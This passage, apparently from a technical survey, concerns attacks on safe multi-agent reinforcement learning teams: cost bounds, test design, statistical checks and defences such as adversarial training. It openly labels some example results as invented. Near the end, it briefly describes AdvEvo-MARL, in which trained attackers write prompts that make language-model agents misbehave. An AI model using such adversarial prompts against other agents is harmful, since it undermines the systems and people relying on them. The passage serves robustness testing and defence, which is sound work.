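Here *L* is the largest sensitivity of any agent's policy. The constant $c_{\text{ind}}$ limits how much one agent's action can affect the future cost. Let $D_1$ stand for the right-hand side with the largest $p_s$ of any state. For a team that satisfies its limit $c$ without an attack, their bound on the cost of a whole episode under attack is

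$$J_C(\tilde\pi_\delta)\le c+D_1\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\gamma m\epsilon L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big),$$

and their bound for an attack on the first *K* steps is

$$J_C(\tilde\pi_\delta)\le c+D_1\,\frac{1-\gamma^K}{1-\gamma}.$$

Liu and colleagues' episodic bound for one agent has the same form, with $C_{\max}$ in place of $c_{\text{ind}}$ and a 4 instead of the 2 in the second fraction.

### Why the harm need not grow with the square of m

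The $m^2$ in the one-step bound comes from multiplying two worst cases. Let *B* be the largest change in the cost critic's value that one agent can cause by changing its own action, whatever the other agents do. Zhu and colleagues assume that *B* is at most $c_{\text{ind}}(p_s+\gamma/(1-\gamma))$. They show that the attack moves the team's action probabilities by at most *mL*ε, and note that changing all *m* actions can change the critic's value by at most *mB*. They multiply these two bounds, with a factor of 2 from how they use total variation distance, to get $2m^2L\epsilon B$.

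These two worst cases rarely happen together. *mL*ε is an upper bound on the probability that at least one compromised agent acts differently from normal, whereas *mB* is the harm if all of them do. With two agents and *L*ε = 0.06, at least one may act differently up to about 12 per cent of the time. If each agent responds independently to its own false reading, both act differently less than 0.4 per cent of the time.

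A smaller bound follows from the same assumptions, although it does not appear in the paper by Zhu and colleagues. Number the compromised agents from 1 to *m*, and let $\pi_k$ be the team's policy when only the first *k* of them receive false observations. The total effect of the attack is then a sum of single changes:

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_m}[Q_C]-\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[Q_C]=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi_k}[Q_C]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{k-1}}[Q_C]\Big).$$

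In each term, only agent *k*'s action probabilities change. They move by at most *L*ε, and for any fixed actions of the other agents, the critic's highest and lowest values over agent *k*'s actions differ by at most *B*. Moving a share *L*ε of the probability from the lowest value to the highest raises the average by *L*εB, so no term can exceed that. Adding the *m* terms gives

$$\tilde V_C(s)-V_C(s)\le m\,L\epsilon B\le m\,\epsilon L\,c_{\text{ind}}\Big(p_s+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

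This bound is linear in *m* and smaller than the published one by a factor of 2*m*. The argument holds only if the agents choose their actions independently given their observations, which is already an assumption of Zhu and colleagues' model.

We can check the result with two small cases. Suppose false readings raise the probability of rushing from 10 to 16 per cent for both B and C. In the first case, each vehicle that rushes adds 5 to the future cost. In the second, the future cost rises by 10 only if both vehicles rush.

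| | Clean cost | Attacked cost | Rise | B, one agent's largest effect | Linear bound | Published bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate harm | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Harm only together | 0.1 | 0.256 | 0.156 | 10 | 1.2 | 4.8 |

The first rise equals the linear bound, so no smaller bound in terms of *m*, *L*ε and *B* is possible. The second case shows that the argument still holds when agents are coupled. Coupling makes *B* larger, because *B* already allows for the worst actions by all the other agents.

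Zhu and colleagues take the $m^2$ as a sign that compromising more agents may raise cost more than enlarging the perturbation does. The linear bound gives no reason to expect this, because it contains *m* and ε only as a product, so doubling either one doubles the bound. The argument also applies to attacks on actions, with the control share ρ in place of *L*ε. For an agent the attacker fully controls, the limit is *B*.

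### The bounds in numbers

Take γ = 0.99, ε = 0.06, *m* = 2, *L* = $c_{\text{ind}}$ = 1 and $p_s$ = 0.1, and let each step cost at most 1. The bracket is then 0.1 + 99 = 99.1. The discounted cost of an endless episode can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The bounds on the rise, leaving out the cost limit $c$, are:

| Attack | Published bound | With the linear one-step bound |
|---|---|---|
| One false step | 47.6 | 11.9 |
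| First 10 steps | 455 | 114 |
| Every step, K-step formula as K grows | 4,757 | 1,189 |
| Every step, episodic formula | about 118,000 | |

Only the one-step bounds are below 100, so the others rule out no possible outcome. Even with the linear version, the bound on a permanent attack against two agents would fall below 100 only if *L*ε were below about 0.005.

For a permanent attack, the K-step formula gives a much smaller bound than the episodic formula. The episodic proof starts from the states that the clean team visits and adds a correction because the attacked team visits other states. The K-step proof starts from the states that the attacked team visits. The correction is unnecessary because both proofs assume the worst state at every step. The correction makes the episodic bound about 25 times larger here and adds a term that grows with $m^3$.

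The K-step bound also holds if the attacker spreads its *K* steps over the episode. On steps without an attack, the team's actions add nothing, on average, to the clean estimate of future cost. Discounting gives the most weight to early steps, so the formula for the first *K* steps also gives an upper bound for any other *K* steps.

Liu and colleagues read the $p_s$ term as a reason for a policy to stay away from unsafe states. That is sensible advice, but the term has little effect on the bound when γ is 0.99, since lowering $p_s$ from 1 to 0 only reduces the bracket from 100 to 99. Almost all of the bound comes from assuming that one wrong action could make every later step unsafe.

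A tester can get a more useful figure by estimating *B* instead of assuming the worst. Suppose that no single action by one vehicle at the crossing changes the expected future cost by more than 4. With *L* = 1.6 and ε = 0.4, one false reading for one vehicle can add at most 1.6 × 0.4 × 4 ≈ 2.6, compared with the 0.64 added in the worked example. If the value of 4 comes from a learned critic, the result is an estimate rather than a guaranteed maximum.

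### How harm grew with more compromised agents

The table below shows the measured rises in cost under MinMax-C, with the clean cost subtracted, from Zhu and colleagues' robot-hand results. The last two columns show what the rise with three agents would have been if it had grown from the one-agent figure in proportion to *m* or $m^2$.

| Algorithm | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 3 if linear | m = 3 if quadratic |
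|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 40.4 | 60.3 | 63.7 | 121.2 | 363.6 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 | 24.9 | 74.7 |
| WCMASAC | 6.0 | 11.6 | 19.1 | 18.0 | 54.0 |
| HASAC-Lag | 8.4 | 16.2 | 19.9 | 25.2 | 75.6 |

None of the four increases is close to quadratic. WCMASAC's is roughly linear, and compromising one agent in the MACPO team already caused nearly two thirds of the harm that compromising three did. The published $m^2$ is therefore a poor guide to the effect of compromising an extra agent. These results don't test either bound, because an upper bound doesn't determine how the harm grows beneath it, and the spreads are wide.

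Choosing victims at random could alone make the average safety cost grow linearly with the number of victims. The safety cost here depends on one finger, so suppose that only one of the six agents can cause harm, that attacking it adds 36 to the cost, and that the tester draws new victims for each episode. Attacking one, two or three agents would then include that agent in one sixth, one third or one half of episodes, raising the average cost by 6, 12 or 18. These averages are close to WCMASAC's, but a breakdown by victim would show a rise of 36 whenever that agent was attacked and no rise otherwise.

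Testers can also underestimate the harm if they extrapolate from one compromised agent. With one compromised agent, MinMax-R, the variant that uses the reward critic, raised the MAPPO-Lagrangian team's cost by only 0.5, which a tester would have considered harmless. The increase was 1.9 with two compromised agents and 12.9 with three.

In the locomotion task, cost rose with *m* for all four algorithms, most steeply under MinMax-R and Max Reward. Zhu and colleagues varied both settings for two teams, and in both, adding compromised agents had a larger effect than enlarging the perturbation. This result supports their advice about *m* better than the theory does, although it comes from one task.

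### When a larger perturbation does less harm

Liu and colleagues found that cost generally rose with ε on their single robots, except under the MAD attack. The pattern is less regular in teams. On the robot hands, the MinMax attacks on WCMASAC worked best at about ε = 0.06 with two or three compromised agents, and between 0.04 and 0.06 with one. The MACPO team's cost didn't rise steadily with ε either, and on the running robot it fluctuated within a similar range once ε passed 0.04.

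A perfect attacker would never do worse with a larger budget, because it could still make every change the smaller budget allowed. If the measured cost falls as the budget grows, the attack has failed to find the best false observations, or the difference is noise. The search may take too few steps or steps of the wrong size. For example, ten steps of at most 0.004 each can't move a reading by more than 0.04, whatever ε is. Larger changes may also push agents towards actions that the critic seldom encountered in training, where its predictions are less reliable. MC and MinMax also plan only one step at a time, so a change that looks more harmful now may lead the agents to a safer position later.

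The result for each budget should be the highest cost that any attack within that budget produced. If an attack designed for ε = 0.06 adds 20 to the cost and one designed for 0.10 adds only 15, an attacker with a budget of 0.10 can still use the first attack and add 20. A curve that falls as ε grows therefore doesn't show that the team copes better with large errors than with small ones. Taking the highest of several noisy averages exaggerates the harm, so the tester should rerun the attack with the highest average on new episodes.

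### Ranges to sweep

The values of ε should be based on the accuracy of the real sensors. If B's estimate of A's position is normally accurate to 20 centimetres, a reasonable range is 10, 20, 40 and 80 centimetres. Speed needs its own range, because 0.4 metres and 0.4 metres per second are not equally plausible errors. The simplest solution is to divide each reading by its normal error, so that ε is a multiple of that error.

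Two extra values of ε help check the test itself. At ε = 0, the attacked cost should match the clean cost, apart from sampling noise. At an implausibly large ε, a working attack should cause obvious harm in most tasks. If it doesn't, a fault in the attack code or search settings is a more likely explanation than a perfectly robust team.

The tester should raise *m* to at least one agent more than seems plausible, because harm may appear only when several agents are compromised. Testing attacks that last one step, a few well-timed steps and the whole episode shows whether a brief attack is enough. At the crossing, four values of ε, seven sets of victims and three durations make 84 combinations. If each combination runs for 100 episodes of 20 steps and each false reading takes 0.6 seconds to compute, the full sweep takes 28 hours.

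The same approach quickly becomes impractical for larger tasks. With six agents and 41 sets of victims, running 100 episodes of 1,000 steps for each set at each of four values of ε takes nearly four months on one simulator at the same speed. The tester can first run a few episodes for every set at one intermediate ε, then use the remaining time on the sets where attacks do the most harm.

The sweep should find the weakest attack that breaks the cost limit. Suppose the team at the crossing exceeds its limit when B's position readings are off by 40 centimetres, or when B's and C's are both off by 20. If 20 centimetres is the sensors' normal error, the second result is more urgent, because the attacker needs errors no larger than those the vehicles already encounter.

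## Running the test and judging the result

Before running an attack, a tester should write down the claim under test. *Co2PO* (2026), which presents a training method that lets agents share warnings, reports that its "final policies satisfy the cost constraint during evaluation". That claim covers only the team's cost in a simulator without faulty sensors or attackers.

For the crossing, a fuller claim might assume an attacker who alters only B's readings, each by at most 0.4 metres or 0.4 metres per second. It would state that, under this attack, the mean safety cost is at most 2 per episode and no more than 5 per cent of episodes have a cost above 2. It would also state that A and C each spend an average of at most 1 step per episode within 2 metres of another vehicle. Fixing these limits in advance stops the tester from relaxing them after seeing the results.

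### The clean team

The tester measures clean cost first, because the team may already be over its limit. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained teams with a cost limit of 25 per episode. With no attacker, MACPO exceeded the limit in four of the seven multi-agent tasks they list, by up to 30 per cent, while MAPPO-Lagrangian stayed within it in all seven. Those four MACPO teams were already unsafe, so an attack could make them worse but could not be what made them unsafe.

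The measurement has to use the exact version of the policy that will be deployed, because clean cost changes during training. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), MACPO met tight cost limits in all three robot tasks after 1 million training steps, when it still earned very little reward. After 10 million steps, it met the limit in only one task.

### Noise, then attacks

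The next test uses random noise with the same perturbation budget as the attacks. Zhu and colleagues draw each error at random between −ε and ε. With ε = 0.4, the average size of an error is only 0.2, whereas the attack in the earlier worked example pushed both readings to the full 0.4. Noise that changes at every step also partly cancels out. A tester can make the comparison fairer with two more noise runs. In one, every error is either +0.4 or −0.4. In the other, the errors stay fixed for a whole episode, as they would with a badly calibrated sensor. If the team breaks the limit in any of these runs, it is unreliable even without an attacker.

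The tester then runs the attacks across the range of strengths chosen earlier. At least one attack should be guided by the cost critic and one by the reward critic, since each was the strongest in some tasks. If the claim covers hostile agents, the tester trains one and reports the avoidable cost separately. Every run should use the same starting positions and random numbers, which makes differences between attacks easier to detect.

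Here are invented results for the crossing at ε = 0.4, with 300 episodes per row. Every near miss involves B, so B's near-miss count is also the team's safety cost.

| Condition | A | B (team cost) | C | Episodes above 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2% | 26.5 |
| Random noise | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 4% | 26.3 |
| MAD | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1% | 24.9 |
| MC | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 22% | 26.4 |
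| MinMax-C | 1.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 31% | 26.5 |

This team would have passed a test that used only noise and MAD. Under MC the mean cost is still below 2, but A exceeds its own limit and 22 per cent of episodes have a cost above 2, so the team fails two of the three parts of the claim. Under MinMax-C it fails all three. An operator watching the reward would have noticed only the MAD attack, and that attack made the team safer.

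### What the benchmarks count as unsafe

Most tests of safe teams use one of four sets of simulated tasks:

| Environment | What the agents control | What adds to the safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo | Joints of a walking or running robot | 1 for each step near a wall or toppled over (ant robots), or within 9 metres of a moving bomb (HalfCheetah) |
| Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym | Parts of two robot hands | 1 for each step with one finger beyond its permitted range |
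| Highway-env | Vehicles at a crossing | An amount that grows as nearby vehicles get closer to colliding |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Joints of a running robot, or robot hands | 1 for each step above a speed limit, or with a finger joint outside its permitted range |

These costs differ in how closely they track real harm. In the ant tasks of Gu and colleagues, a step spent 1.7 metres from a wall incurs the same cost as a step spent toppled over, so a team can exceed the cost limit without touching a wall. The limit for one group of these tasks is 0.2, which allows an average of one step of either kind in every five episodes of 1,000 steps.

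The speed limits in Safety-Gymnasium have even less to do with harm. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity*, the limit is half the top speed that a robot reaches after training with PPO, a standard algorithm with no safety cost. The limit therefore depends on how well the robot learnt to run with PPO, not on the speed at which it would fall or damage itself. For teams, Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Multi-Agent* reports that the developers set thresholds by experiment for eight ways of dividing robots among agents. When six agents controlled HalfCheetah, Ji and colleagues found that a team trained on reward alone broke the speed limit on about 980 steps per episode, roughly 39 times the cost limit.

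The hand tasks are more closely linked to real damage. The Safety-Gymnasium documentation justifies the joint limits by noting that excessive control can seriously damage real equipment. But in one of these tasks, the joint can move 20 degrees either way and the cost starts at 10 degrees, so it counts steps in the outer half of the joint's range whether or not they would damage anything.

Highway-env's cost comes closest to measuring danger because it uses the time to collision, but it still misses some cases. Two vehicles stopped nose to nose add nothing to the cost because they will never collide at their present speeds, whereas the distance rule at the crossing would count every step. Zhu and colleagues also scale the cost to keep it comparable with the reward, so a total of 5 means little without the scaling constant.

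Ji and colleagues warn that results from their simulated tasks may not transfer to complex real applications, and that the tasks leave out safety constraints for robots that work with people. A tester can partly address this by recording physical quantities as well as the cost, such as the smallest distance between vehicles or the force on a joint. At the crossing, a step with the vehicles 1.9 metres apart and a step with them 0.9 metres apart both receive a cost of 1, but only the second would be a collision between real cars.

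### Whether one disturbance can stand in for another

A full set of attacks takes a lot of computing time. Testers could run fewer if a team of agents that withstood one kind of disturbance could be trusted to withstand the rest, but early researchers assumed they had to check each kind. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presented MARLSafe, the first framework for testing the robustness of cooperative teams. An algorithm counts as secure under MARLSafe only if it withstands attacks on states, actions and rewards. In StarCraft battles, many of the leading algorithms did poorly on all three.

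In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) collected far more data. Their 18 tasks involved robot hands, quadcopters, traffic lights and power grids. For each task, they trained 34 versions of the team with different algorithms and settings, five times each. They tested every trained team under 27 conditions, one without a disturbance and 26 with one, for a total of 82,620 experiments (5 × 34 × 18 × 27).

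The 26 settings come from 13 disturbances, each used to measure both robustness and resilience. Six disturbances alter observations, six alter actions, and one varies the environment, for example by changing an object's mass. The alterations range from random noise to attacks trained by reinforcement learning. To measure robustness, Li and colleagues recorded the reward while the disturbance continued. To measure resilience, they removed the disturbance, started a new episode from the state it had produced, and recorded how well the team recovered.

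A team's robustness to one kind of disturbance was a poor predictor of its robustness to another. Scores for two observation disturbances, or for two action disturbances, tended to rise and fall together, but scores for an observation disturbance and an action disturbance were much less closely related. MADDPG coped better with altered actions, while MAPPO and its relative HAPPO coped better with altered observations. Li and colleagues also found that robustness to disturbances affecting one agent was weakly related to robustness to disturbances affecting all agents.

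They describe these pairs as "uncorrelated", which overstates their evidence. Their statistical test shows that the correlations between kinds are lower than those within a kind, not that they are zero. The test also treats the pairs of disturbances as independent, although many pairs share a disturbance. In the comparison between one agent and all agents, the single agent received a budget of 0.2 and the whole team a budget of 0.1, so some of the difference may come from the size of the disturbance rather than the number of agents.

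Teams that earned more reward in normal conditions usually did better under mild disturbances too, but this relationship weakened as disturbances became more severe. Robustness kept changing during training after performance in normal conditions had levelled off, which is another reason to test the final version of the policy.

All these results measure reward, so they don't show whether safety cost follows the same pattern. Until someone repeats the study with a safety cost, a tester has no good reason to use an observation attack in place of a hostile agent. The resilience test is easy to adapt. At the crossing, the tester could falsify B's readings for two seconds, stop, and count the near misses afterwards. A team that keeps having near misses once the readings are correct again has a different fault from one that recovers at once.

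### Comparing attacks with wide spreads

Safety cost varies a lot between episodes, so a difference between two attacks may be chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attack X gives a mean cost of 3.1 over 100 episodes at the crossing and attack Y gives 2.5, and that the costs under each have a standard deviation of 3. If the two sets of episodes are independent, the standard error of the difference is

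$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2}{100}+\frac{3^2}{100}}\approx 0.42.$$

The difference is 0.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.4, so X may be no stronger than Y.

Now suppose both attacks use the same 100 starting positions and random numbers. A difficult start tends to raise the cost under both attacks, so subtracting one cost from the other removes most of that effect. If the 100 differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 1.5/√100 = 0.15 and the interval runs from 0.3 to 0.9, so X is now clearly stronger. Without pairing, the tester would need 800 episodes per attack to get the same precision.

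A comparison with the cost limit needs an interval too. If the costs in the earlier table of results also have a standard deviation of 3, the interval for MinMax-C is 2.1 to 2.7, which is entirely above the limit of 2. For MC it is 1.6 to 2.2, so 300 episodes are too few to tell whether the true mean is within the limit. The tester should also state what any ± sign means. With 100 episodes, a standard deviation of 3.0 gives a standard error of 0.3, so "3.1 ± 3.0" and "3.1 ± 0.3" can describe the same result.

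More episodes make the result more precise for one trained team, but not for the algorithm that trained it. Suppose the tester trains five teams with the same algorithm, and X's lead over Y is 0.2, 0.9, 1.4, −0.3 and 0.8. The mean lead is again 0.6, but the interval across teams runs from −0.2 to 1.4. X could be the better attack on the team that will be deployed without being better in general on teams trained with this algorithm.

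Published studies often use few training runs. Gu and colleagues used five, and *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* reports some results from two. With two runs, a 95 per cent interval extends almost 13 standard errors in each direction, which is usually too wide to be useful.

### When no episode fails

Suppose that the tester runs *N* attacked episodes and none has a cost above 2. The true failure rate *p* may still be above zero. If episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^N$. The largest *p* that leaves at least a 5 per cent chance of this result satisfies

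$$(1-p)^N=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. These are the exact upper limits at 95 per cent confidence:

| Episodes without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Gu and colleagues list 32 evaluation episodes in their settings. That may be enough to estimate an average cost, but a team that fails in one episode out of 12 could still plausibly pass all 32. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 episodes, a tester needs about 3,000 episodes without a failure. If each false reading takes 0.6 seconds to compute, those episodes would take 10 hours at the crossing and about three weeks in a task with 1,000 steps per episode.

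The limit applies only to the attacker in the test, because the formula treats episodes as random draws from one fixed set of conditions, and a different attack changes those conditions. If MC fails in 300 episodes against B, its success rate against B is probably below 1 per cent, but an attack that falsifies both B's and C's readings might succeed every time. Running three attacks for 300 episodes each gives a separate limit of 1 per cent for each attack, not a combined limit of 3/900, and gives no limit for a fourth attack.

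### When the attack is at fault

An attack can fail because the team is robust or because the attack is poor. To tell the difference, the tester can trace a single false reading to its effect. Suppose an attack on B causes no extra near misses. The tester checks whether B's reading changed, whether B then braked differently, whether the cost critic predicted a higher cost, and whether the real cost rose. If B's reading changed but its braking didn't, the search may not have found the readings that matter. If the predicted cost rose but the real cost didn't, the critic is probably wrong, and the tester can retrain it on attacked episodes.

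Running the attack on a team with a known weakness also helps, because an attack that can't harm a fragile team provides little evidence about a strong one. The fragile team needs to have few safety violations when it isn't under attack, because an attack can add almost no violations to a team that already breaks its speed limit at nearly every step.

An adaptive attack is one the tester designs for the particular team, including its defences, and revises after each failure. Suppose the developers round B's estimate of A's position to the nearest half metre before B's policy receives it. Tiny changes to the estimate usually don't change B's action, so the gradient is zero, MC never moves away from the true reading, and the attack causes no harm in 300 episodes.

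The rounding has made B easier to mislead. If the true estimate is 12.2 metres, B's policy receives 12.0. A false reading that adds 10 centimetres gives 12.3, which rounds to 12.5, so the policy's input moves by half a metre. An attacker who knows about the rounding would ignore the gradient and try a few shifts directly. Zhu and colleagues suggest this kind of trial-and-error search for controllers without usable gradients.

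Adaptive testing has no natural end, since the next attack might always work. Testers can reasonably stop once several different attacks have each been given more computing time and better information without raising the cost further. The test report should state how much time and information each attack had, so readers can judge how hard the tester tried.

### A limit promised only for clean conditions

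If a team fails the test, its developers may object that the attack doesn't refute their claim, which was only that the team meets the cost limit without an attacker. They are right about the training problem, which limits only the clean policy's cost, so $J_C(\pi)\le c$ can hold even when $J_C(\tilde\pi_\delta)>c$. Gu and colleagues' main theorem also covers only policies that act on true observations, so no observation attack can contradict it.

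The attack does refute a claim that covers the attacker, such as the one written for the crossing. If such an attacker might be present on the road, the attack also refutes the looser claim that a team is safe to use there because it met its limit in simulation. The tester should agree on the claim with the developers before the test, because otherwise the developers can fall back on the narrower claim whenever an attack succeeds.

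The objection is weakest when ordinary sensor errors break the limit. If B's position estimates are normally off by 20 centimetres, and random errors of that size push the mean cost above 2, the promise covers conditions that the vehicles will rarely meet. The objection is stronger if random errors leave the cost within the limit and only a carefully chosen sequence of false readings breaks it. The attack then shows that harmful readings exist, but it doesn't show that anyone is likely to produce them.

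An accurate verdict on the team in the invented table would be that its mean cost was 1.0 with no attacker but rose to 2.4, above its limit of 2, when an attacker with access to the team's policies and critics altered B's readings by up to 0.4.

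## Hardening the team and testing it again

The team in the invented table failed because an attacker who altered B's readings raised the team's mean cost to 2.4. Its developers can retrain it under attack, put a safety filter between each policy and the motors, or watch for attacks while the team runs. Each defence works only against certain attackers, and several published defences protect reward rather than safety.

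### Training under attack

Liu and colleagues harden a single safe agent by falsifying its observations throughout training. The agent solves

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi\circ\nu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi\circ\nu)\le c\quad\text{for every allowed attacker }\nu,$$

where ν turns each true observation into a false one and π∘ν is the policy acting on the result. In practice they train against one attacker, either MC or MR. The agent collects episodes under attack, PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy from those episodes, and the algorithm refits the critics so that the attack keeps up with the new policy. The perturbation budget starts small and grows, because a strong attack at the beginning could stop the agent from exploring.

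The Lagrange multiplier λ now responds to the attacked cost. At the crossing, the clean cost of 1.0 would lower λ, but an attacked cost of 2.4 raises it, which gives B an incentive to leave more room.

Liu and colleagues prove that if a policy meets the cost limit under the MC attack, it meets the limit under every attack with the same budget. The proof assumes an exact MC attack, which always finds the most harmful false observations. Each table entry gives the clean reward, then, after the slash, the highest mean cost that any of five attackers caused (random noise, MAD, AMAD, MC and MR). The cost limit was 5.

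| Task | Undefended | Trained under MC | Trained under MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 184.1 | 506 / 0.0 | 498 / 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 79.0 | 263 / 13.5 | 226 / 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 120.7 | 615 / 5.3 | 596 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 89.2 | 270 / 9.0 | 275 / 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 42.0 | 310 / 11.2 | 358 / 12.3 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 80.6 | 122 / 9.0 | 123 / 5.7 |

Both kinds of training cut the worst cost by more than two thirds in every task, but the guarantee did not hold in practice. Every policy trained under MC stayed within the limit under MC, with a cost of at most 3.0, but five of the six exceeded it under MR. An exact MC attack would already have found those harmful observations, so the version guided by a learned critic must have missed them. The policies trained under MR exceeded the limit in three tasks.

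MC training cut clean reward by 10 to 56 per cent, and MR training cut it by 11 to 49 per cent. The loss isn't inevitable, since with another algorithm, FOCOPS, the car in Car-Circle earned a reward of 306 after MR training and 304 without it, while its highest cost under three attacks fell from 48.9 to 1.6.

Training on random noise was a poor substitute for training on attacks. In Car-Circle it cut the cost under noise from 29.6 to 2.1 but raised the cost under MAD from 4.9 to 103.5. Liu and colleagues also tried a method from ordinary reinforcement learning that penalises a policy for acting differently on true and false observations. In Ant-Run, the policy trained this way had a cost of 70.5 under MC, slightly more than the undefended policy's 65.6.

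To train the crossing team this way, the developers could draw a new set of compromised vehicles for each episode. Computing time is the main obstacle. At 0.6 seconds per false reading, 10 million training steps against MinMax would take 69 days on one simulator. The developers would probably have to train against an attack that is faster to compute and keep MinMax for the retest.

### Training with members that fail

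Policies hardened against false observations may still depend on teammates behaving normally. MARTA, a method by Mguni and colleagues, trains a team to keep working when a member fails. During training, one learner, the Switcher, decides which member fails and when, and another, the Adversary, chooses the failed member's actions, either at random or to do the most damage. Neither learner runs after training, so the defence adds almost no computing time to the deployed team.

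Penalizing the Switcher for each fault keeps the team from becoming too cautious. Without the penalty, the Switcher can cause faults at every step, and the team may prepare for so much trouble that it does its normal work badly. The timing of faults also matters. When Mguni and colleagues replaced the Switcher with random faults, the trained team did much worse.

When faults occurred, teams trained with MARTA and QMIX earned 11.1 per cent more than ordinary QMIX teams in a grid world with road junctions and 44.6 per cent more in a food-gathering task. In StarCraft, the gain was 114.9 per cent on a map with three soldiers, where fewer teammates could take over from one that failed, and 9.3 per cent on a map with eight.

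The share of junction episodes with any collision, the closest result to a safety test, also fell. But MARTA has no cost limit, and its convergence proofs concern team reward and don't extend to deep neural networks. Mguni and colleagues also designed it for malfunctions such as stuck actuators, not for teammates that deliberately mislead. To protect safety, the developers would have to give the team a cost limit and reward the Switcher for raising the benign agents' cost.

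### Learning against an explicit opponent

*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* combines a safety constraint with an opponent acting in the same environment, but only for a single agent. The agent must meet its safety limit against the opponent that is worst for safety and earn as much reward as possible against the opponent that is worst for reward. These can be different opponents, which is a problem for an ordinary Lagrange multiplier because it trains the agent against only one.

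Suppose D, the outsider at the crossing, can either block everyone, which gives a reward of −6 and a cost of 0, or lure B into A's path, which gives a reward of 26 and a cost of 4. D tries to minimise reward − λ(cost − 2). With λ = 3, blocking gives −6 + 6 = 0 and luring gives 26 − 6 = 20, so D blocks and the agent never practises against the behaviour that breaks its limit. With λ = 30, blocking gives 54 and luring gives −34, so D lures. Even after the agent learns to reduce the cost of luring to 1.5, luring gives 41, which is still lower than 54, so D never blocks.

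The paper's algorithm, RHC-UCRL, counts only costs above the limit. In the notation used here, with $\bar\pi$ for the opponent's policy, it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\bar\pi}\;\Big[J_R(\pi,\bar\pi)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;J_C(\pi,\bar\pi)-c\big)\Big]$$

with a large, fixed λ. At λ = 30, blocking now gives −6 and luring gives −34, so D lures at first. Once the agent keeps its cost under 2 while D lures, the penalty disappears, luring gives 26, and D switches to blocking.

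RHC-UCRL learns a model of the environment and tracks where the model's predictions are uncertain. In each episode, it picks the agent's policy using the most favourable model that fits the data and the opponent's policy using the least favourable one. Regret is the gap in worst-case reward between the best policy and the one in use. The paper proves that total regret and total constraint violation both grow more slowly than the number of episodes, provided the model's uncertainty shrinks fast enough. The average violation per episode therefore approaches zero, and safe episodes cannot cancel unsafe ones in that average.

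This is a statement about long-run averages, so it doesn't certify the policy that the developers finally freeze. The violation total also covers only the opponents that the algorithm picked. The bound contains a factor $C^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $C$ depends on how sharply the environment and the policies react to small changes. The crossing has $H = 20$, so even a $C$ of 2 makes the factor about a million. Because the average violation shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of episodes, offsetting that factor would take about a trillion episodes.

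The experiments used CartPole and Pendulum, two standard balancing tasks. In both, RHC-UCRL stayed within the safety limit while an opponent disturbed the motion, but its predecessor, which has no safety constraint, did not. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether RHC-UCRL beats other constrained methods. The agent also always saw the true state, so the experiments didn't test attacks on its observations.

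### An attacker whose goal is unknown

Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, prepare a team for one hijacked member that may want something other than the lowest team reward. They sort attacks by severity,

$$\eta=\frac{V_{\max}-V}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the reward of a fixed reference team without an attack, $V$ is its reward under the attack, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest reward that hijacking this member can cause. They divide the scale into four levels and train the most damaging attacker they can find in each, together with the team. Each agent also learns to estimate, from what it has observed so far, which teammate is hijacked and how severe the attack is. Its policy takes this estimate as an extra input.

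In a StarCraft battle with five agents, an ordinary team won 96 per cent of the time without an attack, and the defended team won 98 per cent. Under a reward-minimising attack that the defence had not trained against, the ordinary team never won, while the defended team won 72 per cent of the time, or only 33 per cent without the estimates. A team trained for that particular attack, and told about it, won 75 per cent. Another new attack balanced damage against the risk of detection. Against it, the ordinary team won 10 per cent of the time, the defended team 52 per cent and the informed team 83 per cent. In all four environments in the main tests, the defended team did at least as well as the ordinary one when there was no attack.

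The severity scale is based on reward, so an attack with reward stealthiness hardly registers on it, even if the attack makes the team less safe. The attack that hurries B along raises the crossing's safety cost from 1 to 4 without lowering the reward, so its severity is no higher than that of no attack. The developers could define severity by safety cost instead. If the worst attack raises the cost to 9, hurrying B has a severity of (4 − 1)/(9 − 1) = 0.375, which is in the second of the four levels. Kazari and Dán did not test such a scale.

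*AdvEvo-MARL* also trains attackers and defenders together, with teams of language-model agents as the defenders. The attackers learn to write prompts that make the agents misbehave, and the agents learn to resist those prompts while doing their tasks. Attacks succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time, compared with up to 38.33 per cent against other defences, and task accuracy stayed the same or improved.

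### Hidden malicious members

In distributed computing, a Byzantine fault occurs when a component keeps running but behaves arbitrarily, perhaps maliciously. Two papers from 2026 defend teams against such faults, but neither guards against increases in safety cost.

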